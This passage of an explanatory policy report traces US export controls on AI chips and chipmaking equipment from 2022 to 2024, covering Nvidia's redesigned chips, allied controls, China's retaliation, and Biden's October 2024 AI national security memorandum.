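The A800 went into production in Nvidia's third quarter, which ended in October, so production began soon after the rule came out or even before. Nvidia had known since the August letter that the government was basing its limits on a combination of performance and link speed.

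An analyst told Lee that the slower links were a clear downgrade for a data centre that uses thousands of chips together. How much they slow training depends on how long the chips spend exchanging results. Suppose the chips spend a fifth of their time on exchanges and do nothing else meanwhile. With links a third slower, that fifth takes one and a half times as long, and the whole training run takes 10% longer (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1). A Chinese developer could buy 10% more chips to make up for that, or wait a few extra days. For work that needs few exchanges, the A800 was as good as the A100.

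### Chips made abroad and chips in bulk

A Chinese cloud company that could no longer buy Nvidia's A100 had several other ways to get the same computing power, and most of the rule deals with them.

Because the company might look for a seller outside the United States, the rule included a foreign direct product rule for AI chips. A chip over both limits needed an American licence to go to China, wherever it came from, if it was made with American technology or machines. Every advanced factory needed these, so the restriction applied to any potential competitor of Nvidia or AMD anywhere.

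A Chinese firm might instead design its own chip and send the design to TSMC in Taiwan to be made. The finished chip would need a licence to enter China, and BIS also controlled the export of the design. If a company with its headquarters in China used American software to develop the production data for such a chip, it needed an American licence to send the data out of China. Three firms dominated chip-design software, all with headquarters in the United States, so a Chinese company generally needed a licence to send even its own design to Taiwan. BIS had little power to stop a company from sending a design without one, but it could punish the Taiwanese manufacturer for using it, because American law forbids anyone to use technology that was exported without a required licence.

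BIS applied a stricter version of the rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. They included seven national supercomputing centres, the surveillance companies Dahua and Megvii, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, and the Shanghai centre that had designed the processor for Sunway TaihuLight. Foreign factories using American technology needed a licence to make any chip for these organisations, whatever its performance. This was similar to the rule BIS had written for Huawei in 2020, and CSIS judged that it would put chip designers on the list out of business.

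A buyer could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In 2002, the State Department gave this as a reason why limits on computer speed no longer worked. The October rule therefore restricts supercomputers as well. It defines one as a system that can perform 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and the space would hold 400 racks of the rule's example size. Anyone who knows that a chip will go into such a machine in China needs a licence, even if the chip is within the rule's limits for AI chips.

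About 5,100 A800s would reach this limit, as each performs up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second. The same chips, working on 16-bit numbers at perfect efficiency, could train GPT-3 in a little over two days. The definition suits the simulation of nuclear explosions, which needs long, precise numbers, better than it suits AI, and it left room for a lot of AI training just below the limit. A company could also stay under the limit by spreading its chips over a larger building. A seller who doesn't know how the buyer will arrange the chips may not need a licence, because the restriction depends on what the seller knows. BIS expected the supercomputer restriction to produce only five licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the controls on AI chips.

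### Factories, tools and the people who service them

Chinese firms could avoid all these restrictions by making the chips at home. To prevent this, BIS restricted supplies to any factory in China that makes one of three kinds of advanced chip:

- logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometre node or below, or with transistors that are not flat
- NAND flash memory, which stores data in phones and laptops, with 128 or more layers of cells
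- DRAM, the working memory of computers, with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating features) of 18 nanometres or less.

The condition about transistor shape makes the logic threshold harder to evade. Node names are partly marketing, and a factory could rename its 14-nanometre process. But at about that node the industry switched from flat transistors to ones that stand up from the silicon like fins, and an inspector can see the difference under a microscope.

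Sellers need a licence to supply these factories with anything that American export law covers, including goods that are not on the control list. A seller that doesn't know what a factory makes still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technical data on the list, so it can't avoid the rule by not asking. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence, except where an American or allied company owns the factory. It decides those cases individually, a concession that mattered to South Korea, whose companies had invested heavily in Chinese plants.

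BIS also restricted some tools for every factory in China, including old ones. The 11 types it added to the control list all lay down thin films, mostly of metal, for the contacts and wiring inside a chip. One type can put tungsten or cobalt into a hole less than 40 nanometres wide, and more than five times as deep as it is wide, without leaving a gap. Such tools are useful mainly for advanced chips, so BIS could ban them throughout China with little harm to simpler production. The restriction on parts for Chinese toolmakers, which applied even to ordinary goods, was meant to stop China from building replacements.

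These controls did not directly stop a Dutch or Japanese company from selling China a machine that contained little or no American technology, because BIS did not extend the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines in general. But BIS did restrict Americans who worked with such machines. A "US person", which includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies, needs a licence to ship foreign equipment to an advanced factory in China, arrange its shipment or service it. An American engineer at an advanced Chinese memory plant could no longer repair a Japanese machine there without a licence, even if American law did not cover the machine itself. This restriction might matter a lot, since the Fujian Jinhua memory plant had stopped work after its suppliers' engineers left.

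BIS stretched its legal authority to impose this restriction. Congress had told it to control Americans' help with nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical weapons and a few other military activities, and the existing controls generally applied only when people knew they were helping with one of these. BIS reasoned that military-civil fusion made this hard to know, so it announced that helping an advanced chip factory "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction and required a licence even if nobody could tell where the chips would go. The requirement applied even to factories making flash memory for phones. Apple had recently considered buying this memory from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), one of the companies most affected, for iPhones sold in China.

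The rule deliberately exempted some activities. The new licence requirements for AI chips and the 11 kinds of tools did not apply when a firm inside the United States shared technical data with its foreign employees. Nvidia could therefore keep a Chinese engineer in California working on the H100 without a new licence. A temporary licence also let foreign companies keep assembling and testing restricted chips in China until April 2023, if the chips were for customers outside China.

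### How a fixed limit widens the gap

Presidents had repeatedly raised the older export limits on computer speed, but the October rule has no schedule or formula for raising its chip performance limit of 4,800. CSIS understood that the administration intended to hold the limits constant, so that China would fall further behind as the rest of the world advanced.

Nvidia's published peak speeds for the fastest version of each chip show how quickly this happens:

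| Chip | Announced | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | Processing score | Multiple of 4,800 | Link speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | about 5,000 | 1.04 | 600 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | about 15,800 | 3.3 | 900 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 | 1,800 |

These scores are much lower than Nvidia's advertising might suggest. Nvidia (2022) told shareholders that the H100 had four petaflops of "AI power" and was an order of magnitude better than the A100. The four-petaflop figure is for 8-bit numbers and includes the gain from skipping zeros. Without that gain, the H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 2,000 by the 8-bit length gives a score of 16,000, only about three times the A100's.

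A chip just under the limit had 96% of the A100's processing power, 30% of the H100's and 13% of the B200's. The gap widened with each new Nvidia design, so officials did not have to issue a new rule to widen it.

The limit was not especially strict at first. If each new Nvidia design counts as a generation, a rule keeping China two generations behind would have held it in 2022 to the V100 of 2017, which scores 2,000, because the H100 was then the newest. The October limit allowed more than twice that score. Once the B200 arrived, a two-generation rule would have let China buy the A100, which has almost the same processing power as the fixed limit allows. The fixed limit becomes the stricter of the two only with the generation after the B200. Officials could therefore aim for the largest possible lead without cutting China off very severely in the first year, but anyone planning a data centre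 could foresee that the fixed limit would leave China further behind as chips improved.

The gap in processing power did not have to grow, because the rule covered a chip only if it met both conditions. A chip with links slower than 600 gigabytes a second could have any processing score. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia altered the H100 for China, as it had the A100, and called the new version the H800. Nvidia could have done the same with the B200 as long as the chip test stayed as it was. The rule capped link speed for powerful chips, so it guaranteed only the gap in link speed, which grows from nothing to threefold in the last column of the table. That gap is a handicap in training large models, but a much smaller one than the processing scores suggest. BIS dropped link speed from the test in October 2023, and Nvidia then told investors that the amended entry covered the A800 and H800.

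The thresholds for factories were also fixed, and were stricter from the outset. Intel had begun mass-producing 14-nanometre processors in 2014, and SMIC could already make chips at that node in 2022. BIS was therefore restricting supplies to an existing production line, including older equipment that other Chinese factories could still buy. CSIS described this as an attempt to push China's technology below its current level and put the line out of business. Sullivan had spoken of maintaining a lead, but here the government was trying to reverse progress China had already made.

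### The first assessments

CSIS published Allen's analysis within days of the rule. He identified four points at which American firms dominated the supply of AI chips: chip design, the software used for it, the machines for making chips, and the parts for those machines. Allen argued that the administration had to block all four at once, because blocking any one alone would only encourage China to develop a domestic replacement. If China could not buy Nvidia's chips, it would design its own, but it would need American software to design them and a factory to make them. It would need American machines to equip a factory at home, and American parts to copy those machines.

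He used this to answer an objection critics had been making since the August letters. Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips, by one brokerage's estimate. Chinese designers' chips were worse, so they could not win the customers whose money they needed to improve them. Programmers also had good reason to stay with Nvidia, since years of AI software relied on CUDA, its programming platform. The critics argued that if Washington banned Nvidia's best chips, Chinese buyers would have to turn to domestic designers, whose revenue would pay for better chips, and programmers would write software for them. The ban would hurt Chinese AI companies for a few years, but China would end up with the chip industry it had failed to build on its own.

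Allen accepted this reasoning for the August letters but replied that the October rule also restricted chip manufacturing. Although Chinese designers might gain customers and money, no foreign factory could make advanced AI chips for them without a licence, and Chinese factories would lose the machines and service engineers they needed to make such chips.

The reply is a good one if the factory controls work, but there were reasons at the time to doubt they would work completely. Chinese factories already had immersion lithography machines capable of making 7-nanometre chips. Allen himself noted that they had been buying equipment far faster than they needed for production, apparently because they expected a ban, and that nobody knew how much difference these stocks would make. He also described how Chinese firms could design chips with pirated American software and make them on older equipment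 at home, which he thought would be complicated, expensive and risky, but possible. Huawei was already planning something similar. The objection therefore kept some force, because a ban on Nvidia's chips would help Chinese designers to the extent that Chinese factories could make their designs.

The reply also leaves out the harm to American research, which had worried Laskai and Sacks in 2018 and which arises whether or not a Chinese competitor gains the lost customers. In the first quarter under the restrictions, though, Nvidia lost little, because sales of alternative products in China largely made up for the fall in sales of the banned chips there, according to Jon Peddie Research. If Chinese customers were still buying from Nvidia, few could have been switching to domestic suppliers. This was reassuring for American industry, but the controls were hardly a success, because Chinese companies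 were still getting most of what they had wanted. The objection would be a serious test of the policy only if the government also banned the substitutes.

Allen approved of the rule and called it "astutely targeted", even though he described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of NSCAI's Eric Schmidt, funded his analysis. He also listed several weaknesses. BIS had not put Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, on the Entity List, although its customers included companies that supplied supercomputers to the army. The chip controls applied to sales to China but not to Chinese companies elsewhere, so a Chinese cloud company with dozens of data centres abroad could order 10% more chips than each one needed and smuggle the surplus home.

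BIS would also have to catch people who had much more to gain from evading the controls, which made smuggled chips and shell companies more valuable. Yet most of the recent increase in the bureau's budget was for unrelated duties, such as licensing exports of small firearms. The United States also imposed the rule alone, unlike its controls on Russia. Taiwan said the next day that its companies would comply, but the administration had consulted its allies without persuading them to adopt the same restrictions. Until they did, ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling China many of the machines that American companies could not.

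## The tightening of 2023 and 2024, the allies and China's retaliation

After issuing the October 2022 rule, the Biden administration asked the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of their chipmaking machines. Officials of the three countries reached an agreement in Washington in late January 2023 but did not publish it. The Dutch and Japanese rules took effect only that summer and autumn, so for more than nine months only the American controls were in force.

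Critics thought buyers would get around such controls. Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) argued that countries cannot easily use supply chains as weapons, disputing the popular view that Washington had done so with its place in the chip supply chain. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that it shared the concern about controls the United States imposed alone.

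### What Japan and the Netherlands restricted

Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023. It covered 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, lithography, etching and inspection. The rule did not name China, but companies needed permission to export the equipment anywhere except 42 friendly countries and regions.

The Dutch rule followed on 1 September. It covered some deposition machines and, more importantly, ASML's better immersion lithography machines, starting with the NXT:2000i of 2018. In 2021 NSCAI had asked for controls on all immersion machines, but the Dutch rule did not cover the older ones.

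The Dutch required a licence for machines that can line up one exposure with the next to within 1.5 nanometres. This accuracy matters because a factory making 7-nanometre chips with an immersion machine has to expose the same layer several times, and the chip fails if the exposures do not line up.

In October 2023 BIS set a stricter limit of 2.4 nanometres for machines going to advanced Chinese factories. According to Rhodium Group's *All In*, this covered an ASML model two generations older than the NXT:2000i. American law normally covers a foreign machine bound for China only if restricted American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. BIS cut that threshold to zero for these machines, so the lasers that ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego were enough to bring the machines under American law. BIS exempted countries with an equivalent control. In September 2024 the Dutch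 government began requiring its own licences for the older models, which let it make the decisions itself.

BIS also added many other machines to its control list in October 2023, including tools for etching, cleaning and heat treatment. The law firm Arnold & Porter thought BIS was trying to match the Japanese and Dutch lists (*Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). As a concession to American sellers, BIS would apply a presumption of approval to an American machine if a foreign machine outside American law did the same job.

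### How much leaked

The delays gave Chinese factories time to stock up. BIS had refused to phase in the October 2022 rule, saying that even six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines. The Dutch rule came almost eleven months later, and ASML could ship some machines under existing licences until the end of the year. By ASML's figures, China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML said it was largely filling old orders for machines that make less advanced chips, so stockpiling explains only part of the increase.

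The administration could instead have applied the foreign direct product rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron from the start, blocking their sales to China without negotiation. Sullivan told Schneider that he still wonders about this. He conceded that working with allies "obviously meant China got access to more manufacturing equipment" than coercing them would have. He believes that coercing friends does serious long-term harm, but said he could not prove it. His account is fair, since it is hard to value the goodwill that negotiating earned against the lost time, which was certain and fairly easy to measure.

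Rhodium Group reported a more basic objection from the Dutch government, ASML and industry experts that older immersion machines can also make advanced chips. TSMC had made 7-nanometre iPhone processors and Nvidia's A100 without EUV. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor SMIC had apparently made in a similar way. On this view, Chinese chipmakers were bound to get past a limit at 14 nanometres.

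However, AI chips are much harder to make this way than phone chips because they are larger. In an example from Rhodium Group, a silicon disc holds about 600 iPhone processors or 66 A100s. If the disc has 20 random flaws and each ruins a different chip, the factory gets 580 good phone processors (97%) but only 46 good A100s (70%). Printing each layer several times creates more chances for flaws. A factory that can profitably make chips for phones may therefore still struggle to supply data centres. The Huawei phone proved that the controls had not stopped Chinese factories at 14 nanometres, but it gave little indication of how many AI chips they could make.

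### The new test for AI chips

Nvidia's A800 and H800 had links just slow enough to escape the 2022 chip controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government banned it, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Sullivan now says that the link-speed criterion "didn't make sense" and that his team was "learning as we went".

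On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test. It kept the processing score, or TPP, and added **performance density**, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the new test works as follows:

- A chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its density is 5.92 or more. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence for China.
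- A weaker chip needs advance notice to BIS, which has 25 days to decide whether to demand a licence. This applies if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2.
- Any other chip can go to China freely, unless another control applies, such as the Entity List.

The density limit stops designers from getting around the rule by splitting a restricted chip into smaller ones. Half an A100 would have a TPP of about 2,500, well under 4,800, and a customer could buy twice as many. But it would also have half the area, so its density would be the same as the A100's and it would still need a licence. Only chips with a TPP below 1,600, less than a third of an A100's, are exempt from the density limit. Designers can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, flat transistors either, because BIS counts only the area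 made with newer, non-flat ones.

Three Nvidia chips show how the test works. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) gives the A100's speed on 8-bit numbers, and IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives the speeds of the other two. Multiplying each speed by eight gives the chip's TPP.

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Result for China |
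|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Licence |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Free |

The A100 is just over both the TPP limit and the density limit. The H800 has more than three times the permitted TPP, and its slower links no longer exempt it from the controls.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the new rule and was "perfectly straddling the line", according to SemiAnalysis. The chip used the same piece of silicon as the H100 with much of the circuitry switched off, which lowered the TPP without changing the area. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the 2,400 at which the first notice requirement begins, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 at which the second begins.

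A Chinese company would need almost seven H20s to match the peak processing power of one H800. But BIS had set no limit on memory, and the H20 has 96 gigabytes, compared with 80 on the usual H100. A chip that is running a finished model, rather than training one, usually spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, so the H20 is much better at answering users' questions than its TPP suggests.

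Companies could also train models on the H20. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent, the Chinese games and internet company, had published files with its Hunyuan-Large model saying it was trained on H20s. They concluded that better software had undermined hardware-based controls. Tencent's case shows that H20s can train a good model, but not that the limit made no difference, since Tencent might have trained a better model, or the same one more cheaply, on H800s.

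In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around the limit and it still enabled AI, she would put export controls on it the next day. But the H20 was still on sale in China when she left office more than a year later.

### Chinese companies abroad

The 2022 rule had let Chinese companies buy restricted chips for their data centres in other countries. In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to sell these chips to any company, wherever it operated, if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), this was the first time BIS had used the location of a buyer's headquarters to prevent evasion.

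BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because it worried about resale to China. It expected to refuse sales to the arms-embargoed countries among them and approve most sales to the rest. According to CSET, BIS would probably let a French cloud company import H100s into Saudi Arabia but refuse Alibaba's subsidiary there, and would decide individually on Tencent's subsidiary in Germany. These Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from an American or European cloud provider. BIS asked for public comment on such rentals but did not yet restrict them.

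Banning the A800 and H800 gave Chinese companies more reason to buy from domestic designers, as critics of the controls had long warned. BIS responded by restricting the designers as well. It had already put Cambricon on the Entity List in December 2022, along with YMTC. In October 2023 it added Biren and Moore Threads, two of China's leading designers of AI chips, and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all. TSMC and other foreign factories now needed a licence to make any chip for them.

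### Memory and more machines in December 2024

On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before Biden left office, BIS issued its last large package on chip manufacturing. Its most important new target was **high-bandwidth memory** (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. Thousands of connections let the stack supply data to an AI chip far faster than ordinary memory can. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made the advanced kinds in quantity. Huawei could design a processor and SMIC could make it, but it would be of little use for AI without this memory.

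BIS required a licence for HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack, as used with the H100, moves up to about 800 gigabytes a second from an area of roughly 110 square millimetres. That is about 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, more than three times the limit. Some older stacks that exceeded the limit by less could qualify for an exception. The foreign direct product rule applied the limit to the two Korean companies.

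The limit applied only to memory sold separately. An H20 with HBM3 attached could still go to China, because BIS treated it as an AI chip. The ban was also slow to arrive, and Reuters had reported in August that Chinese companies, including Huawei, were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected it. HBM still seems to have been a good target, since *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified it as the bottleneck in Huawei's production of AI chips nine months after the ban.

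The package also restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. BIS now applied the foreign direct product rule to the machines, which it had avoided doing in 2022. A machine made in Malaysia or South Korea could need an American licence if it contained even one chip made with American technology. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt because they had their own controls. The administration thus kept to its policy of not coercing the two allies that mattered most.

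Finally, BIS added about 140 organisations to the Entity List. Most were Chinese toolmakers, such as Naura and Piotech, or chip factories, some linked to Huawei. BIS also added investment companies that had helped China acquire foreign chip firms. It did not add ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of working memory and its best hope of producing HBM. Toolmakers could still supply ChangXin's less advanced production, which made it harder to keep their machines out of its advanced lines.

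### Huawei's shell companies and the duty to check customers

The 2020 rule had forbidden TSMC to make any AI chips for Huawei, and in October 2023 BIS had told chip factories what to look out for. If a customer's design was for a product with more than 50 billion transistors (the A100 has 54 billion) and HBM, the factory had to investigate further. Factories needed this help because, as CSET explained, they could not work out TPP or density from a design file and relied mainly on what the customer told them.

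In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip that TSMC had made. TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. The US government later learned that Huawei had obtained more than two million advanced chips through shell companies, according to IFP, and considered fining TSMC $1 billion.

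BIS had spent two years trying to prevent Chinese factories from making such chips in quantity, but Huawei got them from TSMC, the best chipmaker in the world. The case also weakens Allen's 2022 reply to the critics, which relied on foreign factories refusing to make AI chips for Chinese designers without a licence. TSMC made the chips without a licence because it did not know who the customer was.

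On 15 January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof by requiring factories to presume that any logic chip at the 16- or 14-nanometre node or below is a restricted AI chip. A factory can set the presumption aside if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if a trusted company packages the finished chip and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A phone processor usually passes the transistor test easily, but a large AI chip fails it whatever its designer says. BIS also put Sophgo on the Entity List.

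The rule, one of the last that BIS issued under Biden, raises the transistor limit for chips without HBM to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS included these increases so that factories would not have to treat ordinary chips as suspect as the chips grew more complex. It did not schedule similar increases for the TPP limit.

### China's answers

China's response began with a legal complaint and became steadily more like the American policy.

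- **December 2022:** China brought a case against the chip controls at the World Trade Organization.
- **May 2023:** It barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips, citing security risks.
- **July 2023:** It announced licences for exports of gallium and germanium from 1 August. Gallium goes into radar and fast chips, and germanium into optical fibre and night-vision equipment. China refined almost all the world's gallium and about 60% of its germanium.
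- **October 2023:** It announced licences for some kinds of graphite, which battery makers need, three days after the new American chip rules.
- **December 2023:** It banned the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets.
- **August 2024:** It announced licences for antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants.
- **3 December 2024:** One day after the American package, it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States altogether.
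- **9 December 2024:** It opened a competition investigation of Nvidia.
- **January 2025:** It proposed limits on technology for making battery materials and processing lithium and gallium, and said it would investigate American sales of older types of chip.

The timing links several of these steps to the chip controls. The gallium announcement came three days after the Dutch published their rule and twenty days before Japan's took effect. Other steps are harder to attribute, because China had its own reasons to protect its lead in battery and magnet technology and was also quarrelling with the United States over Taiwan and tariffs.

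The December 2024 ban also applied to companies outside China. A trader in Europe who bought Chinese gallium and passed it on to an American customer could be breaking Chinese law. The United States had claimed similar authority over foreign-made goods since the Huawei rule of 2020.

In late 2023, Rhodium Group judged that China's retaliation had done little to moderate American policy, and the December 2024 package suggests this was still true a year later. Sullivan's claim that a small yard would restrain Beijing was only partly right. China retaliated against most rounds of controls, and did so more harshly over time, but it did not stop selling rare earths while Biden was in office, which could have done great damage.

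Beijing may have held back because Washington had done so, but it may also have been saving its strongest measure or still preparing the legal powers to use it. The measures China took fit all three explanations. Whatever the reason, the United States had time to find other suppliers and did not use it well. Sullivan told Schneider that the administration had known about the country's dependence on Chinese rare earths and had taken steps to reduce it, but with "not enough alacrity".

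### Whether the yard kept growing

Arnold & Porter made the charge in the title of its note on the October 2023 rules, and CSET used "a bigger yard" as a heading. By the end of 2024 the case was stronger:

| | October 2022 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | TPP of 4,800 and fast links | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 if dense; notice for some weaker chips |
| Destinations for AI chips | China and Macau | 43 more countries, and Chinese-owned firms everywhere |
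| Memory | Supplies to advanced memory factories | The same, and HBM itself |
| Chipmaking tools | 11 new types | Many more in 2023, then 24 further types |
| Foreign-made tools | Work by Americans | Also many of the machines themselves |
| Organisations | Stricter rule for 28 already listed | 36 added in December 2022, 13 in 2023 and about 140 in 2024 |
| Ordinary chips for cars, appliances and most phones | Generally free | Generally free |

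The administration replied that it was fixing gaps in the existing controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) said the changes were needed to "close loopholes" and keep the controls durable. Raimondo said in the same announcement that the updated controls kept a clear focus on military uses and that she would minimise any unintended effect on trade. BIS had also relaxed some restrictions, for instance by again letting Americans who worked for allied companies service machines in China.

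This is a good defence of the ban on the H800, because officials had always meant to keep chips that powerful out of China but had written the test badly. It also works for the headquarters rule and the factory checks, since both dealt with companies that were getting the same chips by another route. The administration also left ordinary chips uncontrolled, which counts in its favour. Sullivan recalled a breakfast with someone he respected in the technology industry who wanted a "big yard, high fence", with controls on older chips as well, but the administration never went that far.

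The defence is weaker for HBM and for chips with a third of the A100's processing power. BIS had let companies sell both to China in 2022, so restricting them meant withholding more kinds of goods. Officials had sensible reasons for both restrictions, since Chinese companies could combine the weaker chips or use the memory to build their own AI chips. But the same reasoning would justify restricting the next most useful product China could still buy. CSET reported that the administration expected to update the rules every year.

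The controls also expanded without any decision to restrict a new kind of product. When BIS dropped the link-speed condition, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, was over the limit, with a TPP of about 5,300. BIS exempted weaker gaming cards but required sellers to notify it before sending this one to China. Nvidia soon released a slower version for Chinese gamers, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

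## The October 2024 national security memorandum on AI

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed a memorandum that was mostly about helping the United States move faster in AI. The chip rules, whose last big package came five weeks later, were meant to slow China down. In the memorandum, Biden ordered federal agencies to attract AI researchers, speed up data centre construction, protect AI companies' secrets and give soldiers and intelligence analysts the best models.

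A national security memorandum is a written order from the president to the executive branch. Such directives became an important source of policy after the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). Many are classified, and each new president tends to rename them. They stay in force after the president leaves office unless a successor changes or cancels them. Biden's memorandum on AI was the 25th in his series, so officials call it NSM-25. He published most of it but kept an annex secret.

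Biden had committed to the memorandum a year earlier, in an executive order on AI. Section 4.8 of that order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave Sullivan and a deputy chief of staff 270 days to oversee the drafting. The draft had to cover how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI, what safeguards they needed where people's rights or safety were at stake, and how to respond to adversaries' use of AI. The drafters added the aim of leading the world in AI, which section 4.8 did not mention, and put it first.

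### The three aims, and the orders behind the first

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to continue building an international framework for governing AI. For the third, it gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting shared norms, including guidance on dealing with competitors.

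Biden justified the first aim by saying that the country had a head start, but that competitors might soon spend amounts on research that American developers could not match without government help. Like Sullivan in his 2022 speech, he gave no figure for the lead. The policy was to "preserve and expand" American advantages.

Biden also declared it a national security priority to let foreigners with advanced AI skills work in the United States. He ordered the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security to use every available legal power to bring in experts on AI and chip design, after vetting them, and gave Sullivan 90 days to bring agencies together to look for ways to speed up visas. The 2022 chip rule had reflected a similar preference by letting Nvidia keep its Chinese engineers in California without new licences. But the president can't create more permanent residence permits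 by memorandum, and Sullivan asked Congress to provide them for science and engineering graduates.

The memorandum also directed the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate efforts to speed up permits for data centres, clean power plants, transmission lines and fibre-optic cables. In a speech the same day at the National Defense University in Washington, Sullivan said the country had to add "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power in the next few years or risk falling behind. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The memorandum provided no money for this. Sullivan complained that federal funding for non-defence research had fallen that year, while China was raising its science and technology budget by 10% a year.

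Biden also wanted better protection against spies. He gave officials 90 days to recommend changes to the government's intelligence priorities that would help agencies better detect threats to AI companies and chipmakers. Sullivan said this would make such threats a top-tier priority, with more staff and money. The intelligence agencies had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways a foreign power could disrupt them. The committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would expose an American company's training methods.

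The memorandum put particular emphasis on "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper to recreate or use a model. The main example is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Chip controls depend on keeping the weights secret. If an American developer spends three months training a model on 20,000 chips that China is not allowed to buy, a thief who copies the weights gets the same model without having to train it. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but in October 2024 Chinese companies could freely buy Nvidia's H20, which was well suited to running models.

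Finally, Biden gave the AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department's standards agency, the job of testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Within 180 days, it was to try to test at least two of these models before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department were to develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks. Developers could refuse to take part in any of the testing.

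Sullivan argued that testing would help the United States stay ahead because the country could not lead the world if people did not trust its AI systems. Testing would also show officials what the newest models could do. The government needed this information more than it had with nuclear power or space flight because, as Sullivan pointed out, private companies were leading AI research.

### A lead in using AI

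Sullivan told the officers at the university that American technology companies had given the country "a real national security lead, a lead that we want to extend". But he warned that if the government did not deploy AI faster and more widely, "we risk squandering our hard-earned lead". He said that even with the best models, the United States could lose to a rival that put its models to use sooner.

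Suppose the best American model is always a year ahead of the best Chinese one. If American intelligence agencies take two years to approve a new model and Chinese agencies take six months, American analysts are using a two-year-old American model. Their Chinese counterparts are using a model as good as the best American one from eighteen months ago, so they have the better tool. The United States could widen its lead in models by tightening the chip rules, but it could also gain six months by cutting its own approval time to eighteen months, which would not require Dutch or Japanese cooperation.

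Biden therefore ordered the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to set up a working group on buying AI. It had 210 days to recommend ways to speed up purchases and to let companies without experienced contracting teams compete. Agencies were to share models and computing power where they could, because general-purpose models cost much more to train and run than the specialised tools they were replacing. The Defense Department was also to study whether it could develop AI jointly with selected allies.

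Sullivan also cared about adoption because, he said, the experts he consulted disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Some expected exponential improvement within the decade, while others thought progress had stalled or soon would, in which case the hard part would be applying what already existed. A lead in computing power is very valuable if AI improves exponentially, but if progress stalls, that lead is worth less each year as rivals catch up, and the advantage goes to whoever uses the technology best. Since the government did not know which view was right, it had good reason to pursue a lead in both computing power and adoption.

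The published orders placed no new limits on exports, so the broader goal did not expand the "small yard." But it was even harder to tell when the government had achieved this goal, because there is no measure of how well an army uses AI that is comparable to a chip's processing score. Sullivan also promised a new approach to the spread of AI chips around the world, which became the licensing rule of January 2025.

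### Forbidden and high-impact uses

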